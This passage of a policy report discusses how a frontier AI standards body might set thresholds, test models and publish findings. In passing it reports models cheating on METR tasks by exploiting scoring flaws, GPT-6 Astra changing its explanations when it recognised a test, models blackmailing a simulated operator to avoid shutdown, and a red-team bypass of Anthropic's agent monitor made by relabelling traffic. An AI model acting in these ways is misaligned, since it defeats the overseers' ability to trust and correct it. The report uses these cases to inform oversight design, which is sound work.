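where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (learned values) that the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. With 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, training would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, so California's law would apply. With 16 trillion tokens it would take 0.96 × 10²⁶ and escape the law, although the two models would be almost equally capable.

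Developers can estimate computation before training starts, which makes it a convenient basis for a threshold. But it doesn't measure ability, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's skill with far less computation.

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would first set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which only a handful of models on the market exceed, and later replace it with a capability test. He would also let officials designate individual companies that had clearly organised themselves to stay below the threshold. Anthropic has suggested financial criteria for companies instead, but these could miss a startup with a dangerous model and little revenue.

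In Thomas's design, the government supervisor sets the membership threshold, because membership determines who pays for compliance and who helps write the rules. Established companies could otherwise set it to their own advantage.

Foreign developers would have to follow the rules without a vote. American cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only after the industry body had certified it. For open-weight models, the supervisor would keep a register of versions that had passed publicly funded tests, and companies deploying them would have to attest that they hadn't weakened the safeguards. Thomas concedes that a determined user could still obtain an unapproved foreign model, but he expects the rules to work better for businesses, which account for most use.

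### Who drafts, who votes and who can force a change

FINRA usually makes a rule in four steps:

1. FINRA's staff draft the rule, often with advice from committees that include people from member firms.
2. FINRA's board approves the draft. For important rules, FINRA may ask the public for comments before going further.
3. FINRA files the rule with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes it for comment.
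4. The Commission approves the rule if it is consistent with securities law, and otherwise rejects it. This can take up to 240 days from publication if the rule is contentious.

Member firms elect some of FINRA's board but don't vote on individual rules. The Commission can also change the rules without FINRA's agreement, because the law that Thomas quotes lets it "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organisation it supervises. It rarely uses this power, but FINRA's drafters know that it could.

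Electricity companies have more control over their own standards. Since 2005, US law has provided for an industry body, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write reliability standards for the power grid under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). A team of industry experts drafts each standard, and then utilities, large customers and other registered participants vote on it. NERC weights the votes by type of organisation, so that the most numerous type can't outvote everyone else, and a standard needs a two-thirds majority. If it passes, NERC's board adopts it and sends it to FERC.

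FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a specific matter. It can't write the standard itself.

| | Securities and Exchange Commission over FINRA | FERC over NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes on a draft | FINRA's board | Industry voters, then NERC's board |
| Government must approve | Yes | Yes |
| Government can get a rule on a topic it chooses | Yes, by writing one | Yes, by ordering a proposal |
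| Government can rewrite the text | Yes | No |

FERC's narrower power can get results quickly. After gunmen damaged an electrical substation in California in 2013, FERC ordered NERC in March 2014 to propose a physical security standard within 90 days, and NERC met the deadline. But under NERC's original procedure, industry voters could defeat a standard that FERC had ordered. FERC objected to this in 2010, and NERC's board later gained the power to proceed without the voters' approval. The board first used this power in 2024, for a standard on how solar and wind plants should respond to grid disturbances.

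Thomas would let the supervisor of an AI body request a rule on a given topic by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Without that threat, he argues, the industry's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. The threat would be credible only if the supervisor had people who could write a good test. Thomas notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission has no equal in overseeing self-regulatory organisations but lacks the expertise and security clearances to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats. He would build the supervisor around part of CAISI, separate from NIST.

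SAFA would have no supervisor, so nobody outside it could force it to revise its standards. Its members could partly make up for this by agreeing in their contract that if they missed a deadline for a new standard, a draft by independent experts would take effect automatically. They would have to agree to this before knowing which standards they would dislike.

### Why private rules need government approval

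Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the US government can't give a private group the power to make rules that bind other people unless a public agency oversees it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry.

A dispute over horse racing shows how much government oversight courts may demand when a private body writes rules. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve the rules if they were consistent with the law, and couldn't change them. A federal appeals court ruled this unconstitutional in November 2022. Within weeks, Congress let the Commission add to and modify the rules. Appeals courts then accepted the new rule-making arrangement but disagreed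 about the authority's power to enforce the rules. In 2025 the Supreme Court sent the cases back for reconsideration in light of a related ruling.

An AI law that copied FERC's powers would invite the same challenge, because FERC can't edit standards either. But if the supervisor could edit standards, an administration could use that power to impose its political preferences on AI companies. Thomas suggests limiting edits to subjects listed in the law, requiring public comment and stated reasons, and letting courts review disputes.

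The doctrine wouldn't prevent SAFA from setting standards for its own members, because they would be bound by a contract they had chosen to sign. The doctrine would matter if Congress required every developer to follow whatever SAFA decided. A government agency could still review one of SAFA's tests and adopt it as its own rule. Developers outside SAFA would then have to comply with the agency's decision.

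### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

In the spring and summer of 2026, the US government restricted two developers' models without a settled procedure. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its newly released Fable 5 model, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal oversight, with Google's following the FINRA model.

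Demis Hassabis published his own proposal on X on 14 July for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. He told Axios that it should be operating by the end of the year. In *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), Constellation Research expected his support to give the idea much more weight. In August he stopped running Google's AI work and said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National. He remains chair of Google DeepMind.

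Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei all supported independent testing and an American-led body, but disagreed on how much control the government should have over it. Within days of Hassabis's post, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan.

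The government's version stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new regulation. 李 reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development on 12 September. Reporters had learned the name SAFA less than two weeks after the essay.

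The most detailed account of SAFA's planned work is in 李's article. The body would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how developers should carry out safety commitments they have already made
- certify auditors and audit organisations

A shared body could strengthen developers' commitments by specifying how to carry them out. Each company has published a safety policy in its own terms, and a common definition of a term such as "adequate safeguards" would make it much harder for a company to reinterpret its promise as a deadline approached.

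In September, the working group was still debating whether SAFA should run its own tests. Some members wanted it to because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to test increasingly complex models. ETV Bharat reports similar doubts in the industry about CAISI's expertise and funding. CAISI could sensibly handle tests for biological, cyber and other threats that require classified information, and SAFA could handle the rest. SAFA could also give CAISI money or equipment, but then the companies would be paying for the government's tests of their own models.

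SAFA's coverage is also unsettled. The planners don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-weight developers, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models were capable enough. SAFA would decide which models needed assessment, so three established companies would control the threshold for their rivals. Thomas warned against this arrangement. However, it is unclear how SAFA could make a company that hadn't joined submit to an assessment.

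News aggregators disagree about whether SAFA has launched. As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, but the planned date hasn't passed. Anthropic has put more emphasis on legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law on 30 November that would include compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, he also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The article also notes that eleven weeks after his first essay there were still no new laws and "no real enforcement".

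### How scoring changed one model's result

In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. A model can cheat by, for example, exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task.

The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by giving a model tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

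p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵇ)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half.

Each way of scoring an attempt that involved cheating has a drawback:

- Counting it as a failure produces the figure of 11.3 hours. The model didn't do the task it was given, but it might have managed the task honestly if cheating had been impossible, so this may underestimate its skill.
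- Leaving it out produces 71 hours. This is fair if the model cheated equally often on easy and hard tasks. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the remaining attempts make it look too capable.
- Counting it as a success produces more than 270 hours, which credits the model with tasks it completed only by breaking the rules.

Because of the curve's shape, the horizons differ much more than the success rates do. If b were 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration, the three horizons would correspond to success rates of about 45%, 71% and 84% on 16-hour tasks. The highest success rate would be slightly less than double the lowest, while the longest horizon would be 24 times the shortest. METR also considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so the two longer horizons are very rough estimates.

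A standard might require extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would then be exempt if cheating counted as failure, but covered under either of the other scoring methods. Whoever chose the scoring method would decide whether OpenAI had to comply, even if someone else set the threshold.

### How test software changed another

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules and goal a model has to work out for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained the two scores with different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the puzzle to the model, passes on its moves and manages the record of what has happened.

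The lower score came from the foundation's Standard harness, which runs every developer's model the same way. The higher score came from its Provider Adapter harness, which let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information a model can draw on at a given moment. In a long puzzle, the record of earlier moves can become too large to keep in full, and software that keeps the useful parts can help the model avoid repeating its mistakes.

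The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, and the foundation treats the harness's score as the like-for-like figure. Testing with the developer's own features better shows what a customer could do with the model. A company would prefer the higher score for advertising, but it might prefer the lower one if a high score meant a delay or more safeguards. A safety test should use the strongest setup available, because an attacker would. A shared body could run both tests, using the Standard harness for rankings and the strongest setup for safety limits.

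### What a common protocol has to fix

A protocol would have to fix at least these conditions before anyone tests a model:

- **Model version.** Testers need the version the developer intends to use or release, with the same settings for how long it reasons. A later update should trigger at least a partial retest.
- **Safeguards.** The protocol has to state which filters and refusals are on. Skill and protection need separate tests.
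- **Tasks.** Some tasks must stay secret so that developers can't train on them, and testers have to replace any that leak.
- **Software and tools.** These include the harness, internet access, and programs the model can run.
- **Effort.** A model allowed 100 attempts will usually solve more than one allowed a single attempt, so the protocol must limit attempts, time and computing cost.
- **Cheating.** Testers need a definition, a way of detecting it and a scoring rule. They should publish the number of attempts affected, so that readers can recalculate the result.
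- **Grading.** If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a sample. The grader shouldn't come from the developer whose model is on trial.
- **Test awareness.** A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in OpenAI's own tests GPT-6 Astra began to recognise when it was being watched and altered its explanations.
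- **Uncertainty.** A pass mark needs a rule for results too close to call, such as running more tasks or treating the model as having crossed the line.

The protocol should also specify who can change these conditions and when. A developer that can propose changes after seeing its score will find faults in the test, often real ones, because every test has some. A shared body could let developers object before a round of testing and apply any later changes only to the next round. It should make an exception for errors that invalidate the results, as long as it corrects every developer's score.

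If the tests and protocol never change, however, developers will learn to do well on them, and testers may miss new dangers. Testers could keep a core of fixed tests for comparison and spend the rest of their time on whatever worries them about a particular model.

### Developers testing one another's models

Developers' own tests often compare a new model with its predecessor. Tom's Hardware reports that misaligned outcomes on one of OpenAI's internal safety benchmarks fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. That result doesn't show how Astra compares with a model from Anthropic or Google.

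In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company ran its internal tests through the other's API, after the other had relaxed some external safeguards. They published their findings in August.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. It also found that they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. On factual questions meant to cause errors, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far less often and made more mistakes.

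Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude models in most of its simulations. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were much more willing to help simulated users with plainly harmful projects. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

The exercise is more credible because Anthropic reported that a rival's model did better than its own. But each company had chosen its own tests, and neither presented its results as an exact comparison. On the factual questions, for example, the ranking could depend on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model gains a point for each correct answer, loses k points for each wrong one and gets nothing for declining. With invented numbers, a cautious model that gets 24 answers right and 6 wrong would score 24 − 6k, and a bolder one with 55 right and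 35 wrong would score 55 − 35k. The cautious model would win whenever k was more than about 1.07, so each company could choose a penalty that favoured its own model and defend it in good faith.

Exchanges like this also depend on competitors' goodwill. In late July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations, but a less cooperative company could have ended that access too.

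A developer can also test a rival's public model without an exchange. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model plays out scenarios with the model under test and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic ran 111 scenarios on 14 models from several developers, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5. Readers have reason to be wary of this result because Anthropic designed the test, but the code is public, so OpenAI could rerun the test or change the scenarios.

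A shared body could improve on these exercises by asking each member to contribute one test and running every test on every member's models. With four members, this would produce 16 results, four of them from running a developer's test on its own model. Comparing the results with and without those four would show whether companies did better on their own tests. The body could also run the tests before a model's release, which rivals would rarely let each other do.

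### Whether incumbents would write rules to suit themselves

Standards have often helped established companies exclude competitors. In 1980 members of the National Fire Protection Association voted on whether its model electrical code should permit plastic conduit, the piping that protects wiring. Steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed 394 to 390. Many local governments adopted the code as law, so the vote kept plastic conduit out of much of the market. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies' conduct wasn't immune from antitrust law.

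Critics suspect that leading AI developers have similar motives. Ya Libnan reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs but companies making many small custom models couldn't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people at the laboratories sincerely hold their views about safety. He also thinks the companies are commercially vulnerable. Mozilla estimated in a September report that open-weight models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones.

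Sacks's objection depends on where the threshold is. A company adapting a small model for its own business wouldn't come close to using 10²⁶ operations for training, and Thomas argues that the cost of taking part would be trivial for a company that could afford to train a frontier model. The objection is stronger against a vague threshold based on capability, especially if SAFA's founders chose it. Open-weight developers would be at particular risk, because their competitors could write a standard that assumed a developer could monitor every user or withdraw a model after release. But such a rule might address a real danger, because nobody can recall an open-weight model. The body should have to show what harm a rule prevents and consider whether another safeguard would work as well.

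Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could also write rules that are too weak, since all three would benefit from a standard they already met and could advertise to customers and governments. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that developers have retreated in the past year from earlier safety commitments and shouldn't write the rules that bind them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that developers couldn't easily game. He claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. He also quotes Amodei, who agrees that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

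The companies' rivalry offers some protection. Thomas expects that for any rule, at least one developer will find compliance cheaper than its competitors do and so want strict enforcement. This is less likely to help with rules that would cost every member money, such as a requirement for long tests before release.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would leave the final decision to government. It proposes a federal regulator that takes advice from industry, government specialists and independent researchers. The regulator's standards could never fall below a level already set. This would prevent companies from quietly weakening a rule when it became inconvenient, but it could also make a poor test permanent. The regulator would need to be able to replace a test with a different one, and somebody would have to decide whether the new test was at least as protective.

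Another option is to open the drafting to more people. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write voluntary standards by consensus. Its *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academics and civil society to help write a framework for managing frontier risks. A broad group is harder for three companies to control, but it is usually slow, and a standard that takes two years to write could describe models that nobody uses any more. Open drafting would suit settled matters, such as the format of an incident report, better than tests of new capabilities.

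SAFA could adopt some of these protections without a law. It could publish its proposed threshold and the reasons for it, invite comments from Meta and open-weight developers, and give independent experts a majority on any committee that approves a test. It could also let any developer take the tests for free without joining, so that non-members could use their own results to argue about the standard.

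### Antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without asking whether they had good effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Companies that are sued by private parties under antitrust law and lose generally pay three times the damage they caused.

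The risk to SAFA would depend on what its members agreed to do. A common test or incident form leaves each company free to decide what to build and when to sell it. A rule that members may hire only SAFA-certified auditors is riskier, because an excluded auditor could claim that its biggest customers were boycotting it. Agreeing to delay releases or limit training is riskier still, because competitors would be agreeing to supply less. A Lawfare article describes a coordinated pause as the most serious form of the problem, although a pause may also be among the most valuable things developers could agree on. Amodei (2026) similarly wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

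Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that, even for lower-risk work, the possibility of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from joint safety testing and sharing information. Federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Companies can ask the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department for an opinion on a specific plan, but an answer often takes months, according to Just Security. This is too slow for an urgent warning about an AI agent, though not for a testing programme that will run for years.

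Companies can also use antitrust fears as an excuse. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has allowed some cooperation on safety for several years. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. A company would therefore be hard to believe if it said the law prevented it from agreeing on how to score cheating.

A body without a government supervisor has less legal protection. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone connections to two Texas securities dealers, without giving the dealers a hearing. The Supreme Court held the exchange liable under antitrust law, partly because the Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review the order. SAFA would be in a similar position if it expelled a member or refused to certify an auditor, so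 it should give reasons and allow an appeal to someone outside the body. Encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect it, because in 1940 the Court rejected the argument that officials' tacit approval protected oil companies that had acted together to raise prices.

The simplest remedy is clearer guidance. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has asked the agencies to say more precisely when companies may coordinate on standards and safety tests. An article in Lawfare suggests the agencies could confirm that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Agencies can issue guidance quickly, but it doesn't bind courts or stop private lawsuits, and a new administration can withdraw it.

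Congress could go further by creating a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which cooperation would be lawful. The Lawfare article suggests using the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information as a model. The exemption should cover only specified activities, such as common tests and incident warnings, and exclude prices, customers and product plans. Amodei has also asked only for limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

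Thomas proposes a route that needs no new law. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can sponsor a voluntary agreement that gives participating companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement couldn't reasonably achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate medical equipment supplies. An AI agreement could cover a common test protocol, and the developers would submit their guidelines to CAISI for approval. To get the legal protection, they would have to accept some of the government oversight that SAFA's planners gave up on in September.

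## Publishing findings and making recommendations

Without a government supervisor, SAFA would have no one with the power to order a developer to act on its test results. It could still publish them and recommend changes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works this way, and by the usual estimate, recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. Frontier developers seem to respond much less often, although the evidence is thinner.

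### From a finding to a change

A finding usually goes through four steps before it changes a developer's conduct:

1. The body sends a draft to the developer, which can correct errors and point out sensitive details.
2. The body releases the finding.
3. Somebody who can act on the finding reads it. This could be a member of the developer's board, a large customer, a minister, or an engineer at another company whose models have the same weakness.
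4. The developer answers, and the body checks whether it did what it promised.

Findings are more likely to survive this process if they are specific. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The system checked only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the system no longer checked it. An engineer can fix a fault like this, and an outsider can repeat the attack to check the fix, but neither could do much with a finding that monitoring "needs improvement".

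Many findings reach the public only in a summary written by the company that was evaluated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the results of outside audits most commonly appear in developers' system cards, which often mention evaluators only in general terms. OpenAI says it also supports assessors in publishing more detailed work of their own.

### The right to publish and permission to publish

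A body has a right to publish if it can release a finding over the developer's objection. If it needs the developer's permission, the developer can block the finding, and evaluators who know this may soften a report before sending it.

METR published its Frontier Risk Report without needing approval from the four developers it covered, but evaluators in the bottom tier of Anthropic's programme need the company's consent to publish.

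The simplest way for a developer to weaken an evaluator's right to publish is to delay publication. Suppose an evaluator finishes its work ten days before a model's release and the contract gives the developer 30 days to review the report. Customers may then use the model for 20 days before they can read the report. If the review has no deadline, the evaluator effectively needs the developer's permission to publish, even if the contract grants a right to do so.

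Computer security has a stricter custom. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if the maker hasn't fixed it. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry. Ninety days would be too long for a warning about a model that will be obsolete in four months, but a shared AI body could set a shorter deadline.

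Redactions are harder to limit because some are necessary. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow them only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators should state whether a redaction matters to their conclusions. This would help readers judge how far to trust a report, but they still couldn't see the missing evidence, such as the passages that Anthropic removed from METR's October report.

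Short summaries have a similar weakness. A developer might press evaluators to omit a near miss because it harmed nobody, even if it exposed a serious fault. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months.

They also discuss an "exit clause", which would let a developer block the findings as long as the public learned that the assessment had happened, when, and for what purpose. This might persuade a nervous company to take part. But the public should also learn that the developer used the clause. Otherwise readers couldn't distinguish a suppressed report from an assessment never meant for publication, and some would assume that the assessment had found no problems.

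### Whether frontier developers respond

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, measured how often developers publicly act on what outsiders find. Stephen Casper and three colleagues gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings and classified 211 as adverse. Each adverse finding came from empirical testing, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard of a kind that developers recognise in their own safety frameworks.

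Of the findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each, they checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

The researchers also looked for effects on policy and found some for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

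Developers may have acted on more than 14% of the serious findings, because a company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings counted as unanswered, the true response rate would be 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true rate. Developers had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

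The study may also miss evaluators' successes. If a developer fixes a problem during a private test, the evaluator may never publish the finding. On the other hand, developers can block publication of some of the worst findings, so those are missing from the sample too.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has the same difficulty with public documents. It invited 178 companies to correct the record it had compiled, but says it probably still underestimates what companies do. It suggests surveying or interviewing companies to learn about unpublished practices. A shared body could require its members to report what they did about each finding, and then repeat some of the tests itself.

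The Belfer study establishes that outsiders can seldom verify whether a finding led to a fix. This seriously weakens a body whose main power is publication, because a developer has less reason to act if nobody can tell whether it did. The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response and follow-up could make developers more consistent.

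### How recipients treat the NTSB's recommendations

By September 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had issued 15,682 recommendations to more than 2,500 recipients, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The agency tracks each recommendation until closing it, which its *Safety Recommendations* page says usually takes several years.

Recipients accept about 80% of the NTSB's safety recommendations, though the figures are old. The board's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives 80.5% for 1988 and 82.2% for 2008. The rate is probably cumulative, because it changes so little from year to year. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which receives most of the board's aviation recommendations, has said it agrees with the board about 80% of the time, as Pimentel reports in *Flying* magazine.

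In the year to September 2025, the NTSB closed 79 recommendations as acceptable and issued 138 new ones, and 1,143 were open at the end of that period. These more recent counts don't yield a rate, because many of the 79 probably dated from earlier years. Private companies received 39 of the new recommendations and accounted for 10 of the 79 acceptable closures. Government bodies accounted for most of the rest, so the NTSB's overall rate is weaker evidence of how private developers would behave than it appears.

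The NTSB defines a recommendation as closed and "acceptable" when the recipient's response indicates that it has completed an action that complies with the recommendation. The classification therefore relies heavily on recipients' own reports.

The acceptance rate may overstate the board's influence. If it covers only closed recommendations, as such rates usually do, it leaves out those that recipients are still considering or resisting. On that basis, an 82% rate means that recipients adopted about 11,900 of the 14,539 closed recommendations, or 76% of all those issued. The rate also gives a new paragraph in a maintenance manual the same weight as an expensive redesign. Some recipients would have made the change after a fatal accident even without a recommendation. Investigators may also avoid recommending changes they expect recipients to refuse.

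Individual regulators can have much worse records. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that over 25 years the NTSB had marked nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA as closed with unacceptable action, or as superseded by a new recommendation after a later crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) cites a journalism centre's count that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

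The response to one accident shows how much the cost and difficulty of a recommendation matter. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about the local airspace in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The board finished its investigation in early 2026 with 50 recommendations. Six months later, it complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to being fixed, though it praised Congress for progress on some. The board has pressed since 2008 for a rule requiring equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft, and The Air Current reports that the FAA has repeatedly turned it down.

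An AI body could keep a public list of recommendations, as the NTSB does, and improve on the NTSB's process by closing a recommendation only after the developer passes a repeat of the original test. An evaluator can often rerun an attack on a monitoring system in an afternoon, whereas the NTSB can't stage another crash to see whether a repair worked.

### Confidential ratings at nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry gets results from findings that the public never sees. Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Every American commercial nuclear operator belongs to it.

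About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches operators at work, interviews staff and examines how the plant handles problems. INPO discusses the findings with the company's management and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where executives whose plants are rated poorly have to face colleagues who understand what the ratings mean.

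The executives share an interest in improving the worst plant, because another serious accident could turn the public and regulators against all of them. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. The executives also face financial pressure, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

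Peer pressure failed for years at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO repeatedly criticised its management, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, didn't fix the problems. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two top executives left in 1988. INPO's criticism carried more weight once the government had closed the plant.

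SAFA could show the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic how each company's safeguards compared. Like the American electricity companies that founded INPO, these companies might all suffer if one of them caused a disaster. But the electricity companies mostly had local monopolies at the time, so one company gained little from another's bad rating. AI developers compete for the same customers, and a rival who saw a poor rating would be tempted to leak it. SAFA would also lack the backing of a regulator like the one that closed Peach Bottom.

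### Public lists of countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards for fighting money laundering and terrorist financing and publishes the names of countries that perform poorly on them. No treaty gives it power over governments, and it can't fine them.

Assessors from other countries examine a country's laws, visit it and judge how well its system works in practice, and the FATF publishes their report. A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve before the FATF decides whether to add it to the "grey list" of jurisdictions under increased monitoring. A listed country agrees to an action plan, and the FATF sends a team to verify the reforms before removing it. The FATF listed Pakistan in 2018 and removed it in October 2022, after it had completed 34 actions. A "black list" names the few countries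 that the FATF considers most dangerous.

In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In a 2016 study of international payments between banks, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that the number of payments grey-listed countries received from abroad fell by up to 10%, but the number they sent didn't change.

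The effect of listing is hard to isolate because countries are often listed when they have other problems that would also scare investors. Both papers try to account for this, but the estimate of 7.6% is large enough to treat with caution. Listing has force because banks have to consider a country's risk when they deal with it, and their regulators can punish them if they don't. No one would use an AI body's list this way unless customers or governments agreed to.

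A grace period like the FATF's would suit an AI body, but the FATF's one year is too long for frontier AI. The body could warn a developer confidentially and give it perhaps 60 days to fix the problem before publishing the developer's name. This would combine INPO's private pressure with a fixed deadline for publication.

### A duty to comply or explain

Under a comply-or-explain rule, the recipient of a recommendation must either adopt it or publicly explain why not. The recipient still makes the decision, so the body doesn't need control over the recipient's budget.

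American law puts a similar duty on the Department of Transportation, which must tell the NTSB within 90 days whether it will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and give reasons for any refusal. Airlines and manufacturers have no such duty. Intelligence agencies that reject the Director of National Intelligence's recommendations have a similar duty, but only to congressional committees.

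Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which of an evaluator's recommendations they will adopt and how they plan to do so, then report their progress. A senior employee would be formally responsible for this, and serious disputes would go to the company's board or another oversight body. SAFA could include all of these requirements in its membership contract.

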